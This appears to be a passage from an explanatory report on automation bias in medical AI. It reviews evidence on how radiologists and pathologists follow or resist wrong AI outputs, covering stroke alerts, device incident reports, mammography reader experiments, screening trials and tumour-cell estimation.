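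A study summarised in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection* (2025) found that the median reading time was 74 seconds longer for scans with a false haemorrhage flag. The delay is small for one patient, but it adds up in a department where few scans show a haemorrhage.

### When stroke software raises no alarm

These results apply to radiologists, who are trained to read the scan. Other members of a stroke team may also act on the software's output, and in April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers because it was concerned that some were misusing it. Its letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), covers programs that look for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. The programs flag scans with a suspected blockage so that a specialist can read them sooner. Scans without a flag stay in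 the queue, and a specialist still has to read them.

Doctors can easily misread a missing flag as a normal result. According to the FDA, the software cannot rule out a blockage, and some products may not check every artery. In a study of two such products at two American medical centres, summarised by the American College of Radiology, the products found blockages in larger arteries about as often as their manufacturers claimed, but did worse in smaller ones. A doctor who stops looking because no alert has appeared makes an omission error, and the patient may miss the period in which treatment could work. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing under tight time limits.

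The FDA's letter warns that misuse could lead to injury or death, but it gives no cases or counts. The FDA based it on "information from real-world use" suggesting that providers might not know what the software was for. The letter is good evidence that the FDA saw a risk, but not that patients had been harmed.

Some stroke software estimates how much brain tissue has already died and how much doctors could still save, which helps them decide whose clot to remove. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that products from different companies give different volumes for the same patient. The usual cut-offs come from two trials that used one company's software, so a hospital that applies them to another company's figures could treat or exclude the wrong patients. This error would be hard for anyone on the team to notice because either figure would look reasonable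 by itself.

### What 266 incident reports contain

Researchers reviewed the MAUDE reports from January 2015 to October 2021 and found 266 events involving devices that they could confirm used machine learning. Harm occurred in 43 (16%). Another 66% involved a hazard that could have caused harm in other circumstances, and 4% were near misses, in which someone caught the problem in time.

In 23 of the 43 events reported as harmful, the harm was extra X-rays, mostly because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. Three involved radiation treatment delivered to the wrong place. In two others, surgeons using computer guidance misplaced screws in the spine, in one case possibly because the needle had shifted in soft tissue and the screen no longer showed its true path. Two reports described deaths, but neither clearly linked the death to an algorithm. In one, a user had changed the settings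 on an ultrasound machine, which hid the signs of a leaking heart valve. The other was an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events in it.

Most of the reports had little to do with wrong advice. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, mainly because of mechanical faults such as parts that moved without a command. Problems in capturing data, including those faults, made up 82% of all events. In 25 events, about 9%, the main cause was an algorithm producing a wrong result.

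The researchers also separated faults in the device from problems in how people used it. People were harmed in 10 of the 18 events involving use problems (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 involving device faults (13%). The risk of harm was 4.2 times as high with use problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

That ratio probably overstates the difference. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause injury even if it hurts nobody, so MAUDE contains many harmless device faults. A doctor who enters the wrong setting and soon notices has much less reason to file a report. Harmless use problems are more likely to be missing, so use problems look more dangerous than they are. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 18 use problems.

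Eleven of the 18 "use problems" were mistakes in operating the device, such as wrong settings or a badly positioned patient. In one, a user working from home on a small laptop screen accidentally moved the target of a radiation treatment, and the later review didn't catch it. Six of the other seven involved a home ECG device used by members of the public. The term "use problem" therefore doesn't mean that a clinician trusted the AI too much.

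### Newer counts

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The increase from 266 doesn't show that AI devices have become more dangerous, because the earlier count included only devices confirmed to use machine learning, while Reuters included anything on the FDA's list. There were also more devices to report on. The FDA had authorised at least 1,357 by September 2025, about twice as many as by the end of 2022, and the number was 1,451 in 2026, according to a National Academies presentation.

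Reports can also look different after an investigation. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the others to problems with the data display but would not fully explain each incident, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion. Another report said that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. It didn't mention an injured patient, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

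Recalls are a firmer measure because they require a company or regulator to act. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, cited by Reuters, linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. One possible reason is that most AI devices are not tested on patients before they are sold, because their makers can instead cite an older authorised product, even one without AI. Faults may then appear only in ordinary use. The FDA also has fewer people to look for faults. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main imaging and software unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

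### What clinicians thought before they saw the output

Incident reports seldom record what the clinician thought before the device gave its answer. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports. They usually did not witness the incident, and they have an interest in how it is described. They mostly wrote about whether the device worked to specification, and in several reports they blamed the user.

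One of the 266 reports involved software that uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart. For a patient who had recently had a heart attack, it returned values of 0.83 and 0.92. Doctors commonly use 0.80 as the cut-off, so these values suggested no serious narrowing. A second analysis gave one value below 0.50 and one of 0.74, and the patient had an emergency procedure to open an artery. The first result was a plausible error, but the report doesn't show whether it affected the patient's care. The doctors may have believed it and changed their plans, or distrusted it and asked for the second analysis.

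Some of the clearest accounts of a person's own judgement came from patients who used a home ECG device. It could detect certain abnormal rhythms but not heart attacks. Five people used it during a heart attack and got a reading of normal rhythm, which may well have been accurate, because the rhythm can stay normal during a heart attack. One of them, who had a completely blocked artery, wrote that the result had made them delay seeking emergency care. Another got a similar result but called an ambulance two minutes later.

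MAUDE is also poorly suited to recording harm from overruling a device that was right. If a radiologist dismisses a correct haemorrhage flag and the patient deteriorates, the device has worked as intended and there is no malfunction to report. The database does include near misses, in which a clinician catches a bad insulin or radiation dose. It therefore cannot show whether following these devices or overruling them does more harm, however many reports it collects.

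The study of 4,946 head scans could compare radiologists with the software because every scan had a radiology report and a software result, and a third reader settled disagreements. Hospitals that use such software already store the reports and results. If they also recorded whether the radiologist had seen the software's flag before writing a first impression, they could begin to count how often a wrong flag changed a correct reading.

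## Mammograms with AI ratings that are slightly wrong

Researchers have deliberately given radiologists slightly wrong AI output on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and counted how often the radiologists followed it. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram at regular intervals, and radiologists decide whether anything on it needs a closer look. About one in a hundred of these women, or fewer, is found to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time confirming that mammograms are normal.

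### What one category changes for the patient

Many radiologists record their reading on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) scale. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* points out that a BI-RADS category largely determines what happens next, though it is not a diagnosis.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Recall for more images |
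| 1 | Negative | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign (2% chance of cancer or less) | Another mammogram in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious (between 2% and 95%) | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer (95% or more) | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment |

A one-category error can be trivial or serious, depending on which categories are involved. A woman moved from category 1 to 2 still returns at her next routine screen, and one moved from 4 to 5 has a biopsy either way. A healthy woman moved from 2 to 3 has an extra mammogram and perhaps six months of worry, and a healthy woman moved from 3 to 4 has a biopsy she didn't need. The most dangerous error is from 4 to 3, because a woman with cancer may then wait six months for a follow-up while the tumour grows.

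A small error in an AI rating can be mistaken for an ordinary difference between experts, as it can with tumour outlines in radiotherapy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* notes that the same findings can lead to follow-up, biopsy or reassurance depending on who reads them.

### Ratings moved by one category

Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led an experiment on slightly wrong AI ratings, published in *European Radiology* in 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with an AI rating, and finally with the rating and a heat map. The researchers had moved the AI's rating by one category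 in 30% of the examinations, without telling the radiologists.

In each AI round, six radiologists read 60 examinations with an altered rating, giving 360 readings. In half of these, the radiologist saw the AI's rating before deciding, and in the other half only after recording a first reading. When the wrong rating came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came second, they revised a correct first reading towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Pesapane's team calls these harmful switches anchoring, here on the AI's rating.

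The two percentages measure slightly different things. The 36.1% probably includes some readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category unaided, as some of Tsai's residents did with ECGs. The 33.9% is a share of all 180 readings, including any in which the radiologist's first reading was already wrong. On the unaltered examinations, the radiologists were right 86.2% of the time without help. If they were about as accurate on the altered ones, roughly 155 of their first readings were correct, and they abandoned 39% of those, close to the 35% in Chanda's dermatology experiment.

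In Pesapane's experiment, the rate was only four readings in 180 lower when radiologists formed their own reading before opening the AI's output. That is weak evidence for a popular safeguard, which Pesapane recommends in a commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Reading first does leave a record, however. Pesapane also wants radiologists to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or change their own reading to match it, so that after a year a department can see where the software fails on its own patients.

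More experienced radiologists resisted the wrong ratings somewhat better. The figures for medium experience below come from subtracting the other two groups' figures from the totals, assuming 60 readings per group in each column.

| Experience | Followed the AI when its rating came first | Switched when its rating came second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High | 30.0% | 28.3% |

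The most and least experienced radiologists differ by only seven readings in the first column and six in the second. Each group has two people, so one unusually trusting or stubborn radiologist could account for the difference.

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a larger effect overall and a larger effect of experience. In it, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the accuracy for each group.

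| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns show readings made with advice, so the left-hand one already includes any help from correct suggestions. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore probably overstates how many correct judgements the wrong suggestions overturned, although differences in case difficulty are unlikely to explain a 60-point drop. The run of ten correct suggestions may have made Dratsch's radiologists more trusting than Pesapane's. Dratsch also used a stricter measure, counting every incorrect category as an error, while Pesapane counted only readings that followed the AI.

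### Whether heat maps help

A heat map is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced the AI's output. Pesapane's team produced its heat maps with Grad-CAM, a common method. An image-reading network builds internal maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change in each map would change the network's output, weights the maps accordingly and adds them together. The parts of the image that increased the output appear in warm colours.

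With heat maps, radiologists followed wrong ratings about half as often, 17.8% of the time when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced pair improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% in the AI-first readings. The most experienced still followed about one in six wrong ratings. On the unaltered examinations, accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heat maps and 86.2% unaided, so the radiologists had not simply become suspicious of all the AI's ratings.

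The heat maps may not account for all of this improvement, because they came in the third round, when the radiologists had already seen every mammogram twice and had some practice with the AI. The team's statistical model also gives a smaller effect than the raw percentages. In the model, the odds of following a wrong AI-first rating with heat maps were 0.56 times the odds without them (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). That would lower a starting rate of 36.1% to about 24%, rather than the raw 17.8%.

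A more basic problem is how the researchers created the errors. They changed the AI's rating, but the heat map presumably still came from the network's original calculation. A radiologist might then see a rating of "probably benign" beside a heat map highlighting a suspicious lump, and the mismatch could alert her to the error. When a real system makes a mistake, the map and the rating come from the same faulty calculation and may well agree. To test heat maps fairly, researchers would need errors the network made itself.

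Other evidence on explanations is mixed. The display in Dratsch's experiment included a heat map, and the radiologists still followed wrong suggestions. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a better result, but its four radiologists looked at images already cropped to the lesion. In an experiment with chest X-rays, explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. Pesapane himself warns that a heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the AI, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

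### When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked

Many AI programs for mammography mark suspicious areas instead of suggesting a category. Such a program can mislead a radiologist by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this with ten readers from the National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers looked at 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial program, Lunit, while cameras tracked their eyes. Lunit scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100, and the readers saw marks on those scoring at least 10.

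The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 alone and five or six with the AI. The readers had seen the same images six weeks earlier, so any memory of them should have made the second reading easier.

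Eye tracking can help explain such misses. Readers sometimes never look at the diseased area, and sometimes look straight at it without recognising the disease, according to *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning*, a study of chest imaging. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* cites research by Kundel and colleagues in which radiologists failed to report cancers their eyes had rested on. If radiologists search an image less because the AI hasn't marked it, requiring a full search before they see the AI's output should help. It would help less if they find the tumour but decide it must be harmless because the AI hasn't marked it.

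Taib's team measured fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected lesions. This fits the first explanation, but the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. The rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the tumour, so some may have missed that area and others may have seen the tumour and dismissed it.

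In the 14 false-alarm cases, the AI had marked something on a cancer-free mammogram, yet readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. They also spent slightly less time on each fixation with AI, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* links this change to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract links it to the false alarms.) On one normal mammogram, the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. When reading without AI, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman, but only two did with it.

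Hall takes the false-alarm result as a sign that radiologists are suitably sceptical of AI marks. It could also mean they were following the AI. A radiologist already worried about a spot may relax when the software scores it only 35 out of 100. Having the AI may also have made the radiologists less willing to recall anyone, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) gives some support for a general shift of this kind. Radiologists read a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it. With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and the share of healthy women whom they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. During the original screening, radiologists had found only 61% of the same cancers. Radiologists evidently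 see more cancers when they expect many, and an AI set up for ordinary screening moved their readings part of the way back toward ordinary screening results.

The same change in where radiologists look can help when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists with four to 32 years of experience (HealthDay, 2025) detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Narrowing the search saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but it makes a tumour elsewhere easier to miss.

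Radiologists also miss cancers when no AI is involved. *Why we still miss breast cancers* shows the mammogram of a 44-year-old woman whose radiologist read it as normal on a particularly busy day. Lunit's software later marked a subtle area with tiny calcium deposits in the right breast. A radiologist who had learned to ignore the software's marks could have missed it again.

### Older computer-aided detection

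Radiologists had similar trouble with computer-aided detection (CAD), earlier software that marked possible tumours and calcium deposits. Alberdi and colleagues tested it in 2004 with 60 cases. Half were cancers, and the set was chosen so that the software failed on half of those. Twenty readers saw the software's output and 19 others read the same cases without it. Those who saw the output found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest where the software had failed.

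By then American clinics were adopting CAD widely. Pesapane notes that regulators had approved it and insurers were paying for it years before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. One of the best-known studies, Fenton and colleagues (2007), compared mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which began using CAD during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by almost 20%, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms did not change significantly.

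Averages like these can hide opposite effects on different readers. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data from 50 readers in a British trial of CAD. CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by about 1.6 percentage points on the easier cancers, but lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers by about 14.5 points on the harder ones. The analysis was exploratory and six readers is a small group, but the result makes sense because the best readers had the most correct judgements to lose on cancers that the software missed.

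Pesapane's team argues that relying too much on CAD marks and doubting correct first readings may have contributed more to CAD's failure than people recognised. The software's technical weaknesses also mattered, since it marked many normal areas. Fenton's results look more like the effect of too many alarms than of false reassurance.

### What happens in screening programmes

No hospital would knowingly use an AI that was wrong in 30% of examinations, so these experiments may be a poor guide to ordinary practice. Results from screening programmes are much more encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the following figures for Denmark's national programme, the Swedish MASAI trial and the German PRAIM study.

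| Programme | Type of comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | Recalls or false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (interim results) | Randomised trial | 6.1 | 5.1 | False positives 1.5% in both groups |
| PRAIM | Observational | 6.7 | 5.7 | Recalls 37.4 per 1,000 with AI, 38.3 without |
| Denmark | Before and after | 8.2 | 7.0 | False positives 1.63% with AI, 2.39% without |

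MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas, and only one radiologist read the mammograms with low scores. If the marks and low scores made radiologists careless, more women in the AI group should have had interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round.

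Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report final results for almost 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. According to ecancer, earlier analyses found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and took 44% less reading work.

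News reports overstated the interval cancer result by calling it a 12% reduction, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it succeeded. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. England launched a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

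Results may differ with other software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and found an average accuracy score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The expected range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96, and the paper cautions against assuming that the average will hold in a new programme.

### Rare errors and vigilance

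An AI that reads screening mammograms can be wrong about few women and still miss many of the cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 NHS mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer but flagged only 54.1% of the cancers. The first human reader flagged 43.7%. Many of the missed cancers may not have been visible at screening, so these figures don't show how many a careful radiologist could have found.

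In an invented example, a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, of which 40 show a cancer that a careful reader could find. The AI marks 36 of the 40 and misses four, or one in every 1,250 mammograms. If her chance of spotting an unmarked cancer falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's experiment, she misses about 1.3 more cancers a year (4 × 0.32). The AI makes up for that if it raises her detection of the 36 marked cancers by more than about 3.6 percentage points.

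A weaker AI that marked only 28 of the 40 would cost her about 3.8 cancers, and it would need to raise her detection of the marked ones by nearly 14 points. In general, if the AI marks a share *m* of the detectable cancers, raises detection of those by *g* and lowers detection of the rest by *l*, the radiologist finds more cancers overall when

*m* × *g* > (1 − *m*) × *l*

MASAI suggests that the gains from AI outweighed the losses in Sweden, at least for the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show how large the losses were. The interval cancer rate implies about 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and nobody knows how many of them a radiologist would have caught without the AI.

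An AI would mislead radiologists less often in practice than in Pesapane's experiment, where its error rate was 30%, but they might be more likely to miss each cancer it fails to mark. The radiologist in the example could go three months without meeting an unmarked cancer. When she misses one, she may not find out until the woman returns with a tumour a year or two later, if at all. Meanwhile, thousands of unmarked mammograms really are normal, and each gives her another reason to trust the software. A proper test of this effect would take thousands of mammograms per reader, and nobody seems to have run one.

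An image may have no mark because the AI never analysed it, so radiologists need to be able to tell such images from those the AI has cleared. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI did not analyse 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its criteria. An old coding error had also kept images from 4,992 women from reaching it. The AI still helped to find 11 cancers in addition to the 106 diagnosed in routine screening.

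### Reducing the harm from missed cancers

One option is to set the AI to mark more areas. Taib's team recommends that manufacturers prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. But extra marks take time. The median reading time in the experiment was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. CAD's history also suggests that radiologists in everyday practice may be worse at dismissing false alarms than Taib's readers were. Radiologists also have a legal reason to be cautious about dismissing marks, because mock jurors have judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI had flagged.

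The right threshold can also change after installation. When researchers connected Google's system to 12 NHS sites, they found its scores had shifted and the threshold needed resetting. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that updates to the AI or the mammography machine can change performance without experienced radiologists noticing. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

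Another approach is to tell radiologists when to distrust the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that sorts its results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. In results presented at a radiology conference in late 2026, mean sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unaided reading. The researchers say that larger reader studies are still needed. The system also depends on the AI correctly identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it labels a cancer a reliable negative, a radiologist could find that cancer even harder to catch than if a standard program had left it unmarked.

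Hospitals can instead withhold the AI's results until the radiologists have finished reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. The AI acted as an extra reader, and any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had not selected it. Radiologists could not search less carefully because the AI had left an image unmarked, and a cancer that only the AI had detected still got a second look. The design gives up much of the time that MASAI saved by sending most mammograms to a single radiologist. The people at the consensus meeting still have to decide whether to believe the AI.

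## Pathologists who estimate first and see the AI afterwards

Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, sometimes have to estimate a number instead of choosing a category. A wrong AI suggestion can then cause harm even if the pathologist doesn't adopt it, because it can pull the estimate partway towards the wrong value.

### Estimating the share of tumour cells

A tumour sample also contains normal cells, such as immune cells and connective tissue cells. Before a laboratory tests the sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells, because normal cells dilute the tumour's DNA. If tumour cells make up 20% of the sample and every one has a mutation in one of its two copies of a gene, only 10% of the copies in the sample carry the mutation, and a test may not detect it.

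Each test therefore requires a minimum percentage of tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs 25%. Lung cancer tests that look for several mutations at once generally need 20 to 30%, according to Hatanaka, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*. *Utility of a Novel High‐Sensitivity Multiplex Companion Diagnostic Test* describes a more sensitive test that needs only 5%.

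Suppose a pathologist estimates that a sample contains 40% tumour cells when it really contains 15%. The laboratory runs the test and finds no mutation, and the patient's oncologist takes that as a reliable negative. If the tumour does have a treatable mutation, the patient may never get the drug that targets it. Underestimating is usually less dangerous, but *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* warns that it can lead to an unnecessary repeat biopsy.

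Counting every cell by hand would take too long, so pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye. Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues (2019), in *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology*, explain that pathologists should estimate the share of nuclei that belong to tumour cells, not the area those cells cover, because a large tumour cell and a small immune cell contain similar amounts of DNA. But large cells are easier to notice, and laboratories choose and outline the area to assess in different ways. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists' estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides. On one slide, one estimated 90% and the other 30%.

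### The experiment

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing an AI's estimate affects a pathologist's own. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or bowel cancer. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen.

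The AI was a working program that located cells, classified each one as tumour or normal, and calculated the percentage. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, and most of the test images came from other collections. It was very accurate on about half of them and made large errors in both directions on the rest. The program made these errors itself, whereas Pesapane's mammography experiment used altered ratings. All participants could display coloured dots showing how the program had classified each cell, so the experiment doesn't show whether the dots helped.

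Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but they could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. In practice, pathologists are more likely to feel pressure from a backlog of samples than from a timer on each one.

The researchers used the 25% minimum for direct sequencing to define a harmful switch in numerical estimates. They counted one when the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. A move from 24% to 26% could therefore count as a harmful switch, but a much larger move from 30% to 80% could not.

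The two-week gap made it harder for participants to remember their first answers, but it also means that a "switch" was a new estimate made with the AI's number in view, rather than a decision to give up an opinion they had just formed. Some participants would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt without any AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so the experiment can't show how many.

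### How often the AI changed the answer

Participants made harmful switches in 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (about 7%) and helpful switches in 29. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same counts in an earlier analysis of the experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the 7% figure.

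The average estimate nevertheless became more accurate. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the AI round always came second. The AI seems to have brought estimates closer to the true values while causing slightly more crossings of the 25% line in the wrong direction than in the right one. The difference of nine crossings could easily be chance, but a laboratory deciding whether to run a test cares mostly about crossings rather than average error.

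Rosbach's team concludes that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not it was correct. The team's evidence is that the pathologists crossed the line to join the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because the 560 include all the estimates for which the AI and the pathologist were already on the same side of the line, and the team doesn't report how many those were. For example, the AI might have been on the wrong side for four of the 20 images, and the pathologists' first estimates might have been right 80% of the time on those four. They would then have had about 90 opportunities for a harmful switch and switched in 42% of them, a higher share than in Pesapane's mammography experiment.

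### How far the AI pulled the estimates

A better measure is how far participants moved towards the AI's number. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the second estimate from the first estimate and the AI's. Leaving out a small constant, it gives

second estimate ≈ 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

A pathologist who copied the AI would have a weight of 0 on their own first estimate and 1 on the AI's, and the weights would be reversed for one who ignored it. These participants ended up a little less than halfway between their own estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight of 0.44 probably overstates its influence, because both estimates were of the same cells and a second look at the image would often have moved the pathologist towards the AI's estimate anyway.

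To see what a partial shift can do, take an invented sample in which 20% of the cells are tumour cells. The pathologist's first estimate is exactly right, and the planned test needs 25%. If *e* is the first estimate, *a* the AI's estimate and *w* the share of the gap that the pathologist moves, the new estimate is

*e* + *w* × (*a* − *e*)

The experiment's weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Using those values for *w* gives:

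| AI's estimate | New estimate without countdown | New estimate with countdown | Does the sample appear to meet the 25% minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.1% | 24.8% | No |
| 40% | 28.2% | 29.6% | Yes, wrongly |
| 60% | 36.4% | 39.2% | Yes, wrongly |

When the AI's estimate is 40%, the pathologist moves less than halfway towards it and still ends up on the wrong side of the cutoff. The revised estimate of about 28% might even feel like a sensible compromise.

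The table may also help explain why time pressure could increase the AI's influence without causing more harmful switches. These occurred in 19 of the 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it. In this example, the countdown would affect whether the pathologist crosses the line only if the AI's estimate was between about 30.4% and 32.2%. With a higher estimate the pathologist would cross it in both conditions, and with a lower one they would not cross it in either.

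There is reasonably good evidence that time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI across all their estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among the harmful switches alone, Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.65 and the average error of the final estimates rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. Neither of these two differences is reliable, because there were only 19 harmful switches in each condition and the errors varied widely.

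An estimate that moves across the test's cut-off changes treatment only if the tumour has a mutation that would affect the choice of drug, the test misses it because there are too few tumour cells, and nobody repeats the test on a better sample. In Hatanaka's study, about 29% of lung cancer samples tested with the two main panels had a mutation in EGFR, one of the genes that guide treatment, so a missed result could matter for a substantial minority of these patients. If a test needs only 5% tumour cells, the sample qualifies whether the estimate is 20% or 28%.

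An AI can also make a pathologist's estimate too low. If the true share and the first estimate are both 30% and the AI's estimate is 10%, a pathologist who moves 44% of the way towards the AI's estimate ends up at about 21%. The laboratory might then reject a usable sample, and the patient could need another biopsy, delaying treatment.

### Whether pathologists simply defer

Pathologists gave their own first estimate slightly more weight than the AI's, even under time pressure, and they followed good advice more closely than bad advice. In an additional analysis, Rosbach's team found that the weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when it was closer to the true value than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. These results don't fit the view that clinicians defer to any advice a computer gives.

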